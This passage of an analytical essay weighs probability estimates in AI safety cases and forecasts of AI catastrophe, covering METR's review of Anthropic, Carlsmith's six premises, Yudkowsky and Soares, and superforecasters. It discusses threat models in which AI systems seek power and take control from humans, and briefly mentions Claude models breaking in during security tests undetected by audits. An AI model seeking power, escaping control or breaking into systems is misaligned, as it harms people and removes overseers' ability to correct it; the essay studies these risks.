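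METR's own estimate was uncertain too. Most of the staff involved thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but according to Brinsa they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. As with the oil price forecasts, relying on one statistical model had made the margin of error too narrow.

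Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). An outsider's confidence in such a case therefore depends heavily on trust in the reviewer.

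### Numbers, defeaters and words

Engineers disagree about whether a safety case should include a numerical confidence. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined the main proposals. They found that proponents usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a comparison with past systems. They then constructed other examples in which the same techniques gave implausible answers. In their view, the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was safe enough to operate.

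Their criticism also applies to the 10% in the RobotCorp calculation, which nobody measured. But a company that declines to estimate the chance of failure still has to decide whether to release the model. If it treats the case's conclusion as true, it in effect sets that chance to zero.

Many engineers prefer finding and removing defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, to estimating a single overall probability. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Unlike a figure of 93%, a list of defeaters gives engineers specific problems to work on and shows outsiders which parts of the argument to challenge.

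But people can only remove the doubts they have thought of. DeepMind had listed defeaters for its own case, and the reviewers found more. NASA added margins to its risk assessments for the same reason. Some known doubts are also hard to remove. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged that no further evidence or argument could settle whether using the agent for a long time might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. Someone also has to decide which doubts are "credible", and a reviewer who dismisses a doubt as too unlikely to matter has made an unstated judgment of probability.

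Anthropic mostly gives its judgments in words rather than numbers. In 2025 it described the risk of sabotage by two of its models as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One reader could take that to mean a risk of one in 1,000, while another could take it to mean one in a million. Words avoid false precision, but they make it hard to see how a conclusion follows from the parts of the argument.

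One of the August 2026 report's main claims, for example, is that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use weaker words for the same possibility, "unlikely" in two cases and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. For someone who started at 50%, four independent pieces of evidence of this strength would bring the probability down to about one in 440. If all four reflected the same underlying evidence, it could still be 10%. "Very unlikely" might fairly describe one in 440, but hardly 10%. The wording doesn't show how far the four claims overlap, so anyone who combined them had to make some assumption about it.

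A numerical estimate also gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute. Anthropic had committed itself to a figure, "not yet by a factor of 2", so METR could compare it with its own figure of 1.97. If Anthropic had reported only that research was significantly faster, METR could have agreed without either side learning anything.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise a different worry, that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that the person who approves a release should have to explain the case, predict what would happen if parts of it changed, and say what they do not understand. They devised tests of this understanding for RobotCorp, but nobody has taken them yet. A decision-maker who understands why an argument might fail is better placed to judge the fallback than one who has only read that confidence is 95%.

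Rough numbers seem most useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence, how likely they are to prove true and how much work they would take to resolve. Suppose a case has seven necessary components, six at 99% and one at 80%, giving an overall confidence of 75%. Raising the weak component to 95% brings the total to 89%, while making one of the others certain brings it only to 76%. The weak component should still come first if its true figure is 70% or 90%, so the ranking does not require precise estimates.

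A company that bases a release decision on a risk of one in 10,000 should publish two separate estimates, with reasons for each: the chance that its safety argument is wrong, and the chance of harm if it is. An error of a few percentage points in the first estimate can change the overall risk by a factor of several. With both estimates published, a critic might accept RobotCorp's 10% chance that the argument is wrong but put the chance of harm in that case at one in 50. The critic could then see that the overall risk is about one in 500, and argue about the one in 50.

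## Confident estimates about AI catastrophe

Arguments about AI catastrophe mostly concern systems more capable than any available to test today. Some arguments imply that catastrophe is nearly certain, others that it is very unlikely. Nobody has been able to check either kind against experience, so estimates based on both need the same discount.

### The argument for near-certainty

The best-known pessimistic case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth would end.

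Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They do not write its goals into it, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will aim for in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect its aims to match its trainers' wishes only in situations like those in training. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. They also argue that an AI system with almost any ambitious aim would do better with more resources and no interference, so it would have a reason to take control from humans, and would succeed if it were much more capable than people. People could practise on weaker systems, they add, but their methods would have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone.

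In *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think it is hard to predict when superhuman AI will arrive or how it would win against humanity, but easy to predict that it would win. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

The full claim applies only if people build superhuman AI with something like today's methods. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by a reader sympathetic to this conditional claim, objects that the book often states or implies the title's claim without that condition. Someone could be 95% sure of the conditional claim and still think catastrophe unlikely if they expect governments to stop the technology or researchers to find better methods first.

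Many critics object mainly to the confidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say the book's title leads readers to expect evidence that the book does not contain. They are not neutral, since critics accuse their company of helping to destroy the world. But Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also finds premises that the book does not fully explain, and Kraus (2025) makes a similar complaint in the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

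*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts the evolution analogy as a prompt for intuition but not as a decisive argument, because the book it criticizes mostly ignores the differences between evolution and how companies train AI. For example, nobody was supervising evolution who could notice human aims drifting and change the environment to correct them. A commenter replied that the book's authors had put their answers in the online supplements.

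The most serious charge of overconfidence came years before the book, in a comment on *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares's exchange with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The commenter found the claims about how training shapes an AI's aims plausible, but could not see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of them when the concepts were so confused and nobody yet knew how to build the systems in question. The charge can hold even if nobody finds a mistake in the argument, because each necessary step would have to be even more certain than the argument as a whole, and it is hard to see what could justify that for systems nobody has observed.

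Carlsmith also doubted that people would get only one try. He expected developers to release systems in limited settings, learn what went wrong and withdraw them when necessary. Soares replied that a large, survivable failure would probably never happen, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. The break-ins by Claude models during security tests fit parts of both views. Training had not produced the behaviour Anthropic wanted and the company's audits had given no warning, but it found the problem in time to correct it.

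### Six premises and three sets of numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides a related argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. An existential catastrophe here means a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential, which need not be extinction.

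Soares gave quick estimates for the same premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters to judge them, and the table shows that group's medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
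| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

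Carlsmith warned that his numbers were unstable. The result ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because in a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to take over. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would double the total.

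Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low and partly blamed the format, citing the multiple-stage fallacy. Giving every step about 50% produces 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also restated the premises as ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares replied that this did not help, because any one of the restated premises is enough for survival, so giving each a moderate probability raises the overall chance of survival.

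Soares suggested treating survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent, careful research culture. If the probabilities of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. He offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates.

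Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. To estimate the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them, it is right to multiply small probabilities. If a hidden cause links several steps, the argument should include that cause as a premise. He also doubted that every step was linked, since the difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon people build it. In the survival example, people might survive even if one or more of the three conditions were missing. If they had a 30% chance of surviving in those cases, their total chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46%.

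The format cannot explain most of this disagreement, because Soares's six numbers still multiply to 69%. With a shorter, three-premise version he got 77%. He and Carlsmith mainly disagree about how hard the technical problem is and how well people would respond to failures. But the format does seem to matter somewhat, since the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median estimate for all six together was 1%. Part of that gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

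The first premise now looks much more likely than it did in 2021. The Lean and Mathlib communities have since certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Even if this premise were certain, Carlsmith's original 5% would rise only to 7.9% with his other numbers unchanged. Perhaps those numbers should change too, because faster progress leaves less time to solve the technical problem. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

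### The argument for well under 1%

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their total is lower because their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The best case for a very low estimate is therefore that people will probably build powerful and hard-to-control systems, but the resulting failures would not grow to the point where humanity lost control for good.

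Carlsmith himself gives several reasons to think so. Companies have strong incentives to avoid a failure that costs a trillion dollars. Smaller failures would probably come first, and governments could respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to greatly reduce their use of nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A trillion dollars is also about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less harmful than the disempowerment of everyone.

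Soares answered by citing the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning that had not led governments to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. These cases show that societies sometimes overreact to a disaster and sometimes barely react. The superforecasters' 5% implies a 95% chance that people would contain AI systems after a trillion-dollar failure, and these cases do not support that figure.

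Sceptics can also question whether AI systems would seek power at all. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines mathematical results meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. It raises five challenges to these results, which include a 2015 model that Soares co-wrote. If the challenges succeed, pessimists lose one of their arguments. But AI systems might still seek power, so the reader still needs a fallback.

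The low estimates also depend on timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives longer-range estimates from the sceptics and the concerned group, who had put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20% respectively. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The wider definition explains some of the change, but many sceptics evidently thought that AI could eventually do enormous harm. Faster progress should therefore worry them more than it should worry someone who considers the idea absurd.

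### Distributions instead of single numbers

Carlsmith multiplied together one probability for each premise. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, Bates instead used the whole spread of answers from a survey of 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. The survey questions were adapted from Carlsmith's premises. For each question, a computer picked one person's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method came from a paper on extraterrestrial life by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, two of whom had also co-written *Probing the Improbable*.

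More than half of the results were below 3%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. But about 5% of the results were at 50% or more, and the ordinary average was about 9.6%. All these figures assume that people invent human-level AI, and they have no 2070 deadline, so they can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%.

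A smaller example shows why the typical result falls. Suppose that catastrophe requires three steps, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
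| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

Half of the combinations give less than 1%. One low probability makes the product small, and a high one elsewhere cannot make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100%. But the average of the eight results is still exactly 12.5%, because when the steps vary independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

The average is the right number for most decisions. If a coin toss determined whether a patient faced a 20% or a 0.02% risk of death, the patient's chance of dying would be about 10%, even though one of the two risks is tiny. Bates's conclusion that the risk is more likely than not below 3% is therefore compatible with an overall probability of almost 10%. The spread is still useful because it shows how much people could gain by finding out which case they are in.

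Randomly mixing answers can also lower the average. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from either person produces an average of only 2.6%, because most combinations represent a view neither person holds. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the average rose from 9.6% to about 17%. Mixing is reasonable if people's errors on different questions are unrelated, but a person who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about others.

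### Discounting both kinds of estimate

Suppose a reader finds an argument that makes catastrophe 95% likely and gives it a 70% chance of being sound. With a fallback of 10%, the overall probability is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%

With a fallback of 50%, the overall probability is 81.5%. Suppose another reader finds an argument that catastrophe is only 0.1% likely, and has more confidence in it, 80%. With a fallback of 10%, the overall probability is about 2.1%, or about 21 times the argument's figure.

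| Fallback probability | 95% argument, trusted at 70% | 0.1% argument, trusted at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 66.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 66.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 69.5% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 10.1% |

The pessimist's result depends mainly on how far the reader trusts the argument. Even with a fallback of zero, the overall probability would be 66.5%. With a fallback of 1%, trust in the argument would have to be below 10% to bring the overall probability below 10%. The sceptic's result depends almost entirely on the fallback, so a sceptic who defends only the original argument leaves out most of the case for that result.

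For Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, these calculations discount the conditional claim. If there is a 60% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods this century, a discounted figure of 69.5% adds about 42 percentage points to the overall forecast. Other kinds of AI catastrophe could add more. Carlsmith's 5%, by contrast, is already a forecast for 2070 that accounts for his doubts about each premise and the chance that nobody can build the systems by then. A reader can still doubt the numbers he chose, but lowering the 5% again because a premise might be false would count the same doubt twice.

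Discounting near-certain estimates of catastrophe may not change what people should do. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything necessary will go right, so a race to build superhuman AI has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. William MacAskill, a philosopher who had criticised the book, answered that the book did not argue for a 10% chance and that he had not disputed one. He was right about the book, but someone who would halt AI development over a 10% risk does not need to decide whether the true figure is 70% or 95%.

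### Where a fallback could come from

Many sceptics point to past predictions of disaster that failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Malthus's warnings about population, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose predictions of collapse did not come true, and asks how long the world must survive before such people admit their mistake.

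Even careful thinkers have made this kind of error. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. The danger of nuclear war was real, but Russell left out the outcome that occurred, in which rival states kept their nuclear weapons and did not use them. An argument that either AI development stops or AI kills everyone could omit a possibility in the same way.

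This record is mainly evidence about how often arguments for doom fail. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe if one fails, and a sceptic who uses it to set both numbers counts it twice. If the record led a reader to put only 3% trust in the 95% argument, that argument would still add almost 3 percentage points to the fallback's contribution. The reader could trust the argument far less than that, but would need a reason to think it was much worse than a typical failed one.

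The record also has gaps, since nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Some warnings don't come true because people act on them, as programmers did before the year 2000. But many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted and could have confirmed them, so the lack of such confirmation does suggest that people predict disaster too often.

Yudkowsky's track record matters most to people who rely on his judgment. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* calls that record mixed at best and says it shows a tendency toward dramatic overconfidence. This is a good reason not to adopt his probability on trust, but a weaker reason to reject an argument that readers can examine for themselves. As The Guardian notes, someone with a history of false alarms can still be right.

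A different fallback estimate comes from how long humans have survived. If *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years, a statistician could be 95% confident that the average risk of extinction was below about one in 100,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of extinction over the rest of this century is below 0.1%. But this estimate covers only dangers present throughout that period, such as volcanoes and asteroids, and not machines more capable than people. Applying it to AI assumes that such machines add little risk, which is the question in dispute.

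Pessimists draw an analogy from chimpanzees, which are less intelligent than humans and whose fate now depends on human decisions. Carlsmith considers this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people choose how to train and use AI. One case that differs so much from AI can't support a fallback estimate of 50%. Ignorance can't support it either, since two outcomes aren't equally likely just because nobody knows how to estimate their probabilities.

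So the evidence is a reason to doubt the extreme fallbacks, but it doesn't show whether, say, 1% or 10% is more accurate. Carlsmith's report implies a figure near the lower end. He would have added one or two percentage points to his 5% for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, and his numbers implied a 95% chance that at least one premise was false. His fallback was therefore about 1% to 2%. He wrote that he would feel much less worried if he learned that a premise was false.

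Carlsmith told Soares that he did not expect most of the risk to come from routes to catastrophe that his premises miss. His examples of such routes are a company releasing a dangerous system by accident and scientists building one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He reasoned that nearly every story of this kind still involves capable systems, a hard technical problem and a failure to regain control. If he is right, it is harder to defend a higher figure by saying that many separate routes lead to catastrophe and so the failure of one argument hardly matters.

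A long list of routes to catastrophe raises the total probability less when the routes share a requirement. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. Suppose instead that all ten require people to be unable to control advanced AI, which has a 10% chance, and that each route then has an independent 10% chance. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 6.5%, and adding more such routes can never raise it above 10%. Deliberate misuse of AI by humans is more independent of these routes, but it belongs in a forecast of all AI catastrophes, not in an estimate of the chance that people lose control.

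### Whether governments should use the numbers

If the fallback is so hard to choose, perhaps governments should ignore these probabilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable model or a good forecasting record. Asteroid forecasters have both cases and a model. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable cases nor a reliable model, and that their estimates are therefore guesses.

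They also doubt that a forecaster's record could help. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows the true probabilities but never reports one below 1%. Evaluators who scored the two on separate sets of events would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be confident which was better.

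This exaggerates the difficulty, because the total scores depend mostly on events that are not rare. An evaluator could look only at the second forecaster's predictions of exactly 1%. In the thought experiment, the true chance of those events averages 0.5%, and about 3,000 such predictions would usually be enough to reveal the error. That would show that the forecaster tends to overrate rare events in general, but not whether the forecaster was wrong about AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds.

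They suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. This may be a sensible rule for legislation, but it cannot show that the risk is low.

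Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events can be useful to governments. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that the probabilities can show who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. In the persuasion tournament, though, participants' accuracy on questions that had already resolved was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk.

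Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can know which policies would increase it. The reader also asked why policies need not also help if the risk is high. A government that considers only the case of negligible risk is in effect assuming that the probability is very low.

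Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that a government owes people an explanation for limiting their freedom, and that a number alone doesn't provide it. Carlsmith's premises come closer to an explanation, because a citizen who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is wrong. Precautions that impose little burden need less justification. If a safety test is worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, a government can require it without deciding whether Soares or the superforecasters are right. A ban on developing more capable AI would impose a far greater burden, so the choice between their estimates matters much more.

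Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of disaster might be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. For AI, it is hard even to define what would happen without preventive work, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters could agree about the technology and still give 1% and 20% because only one of them expects strict regulation. A government could not learn from either figure how much regulation would reduce the risk.
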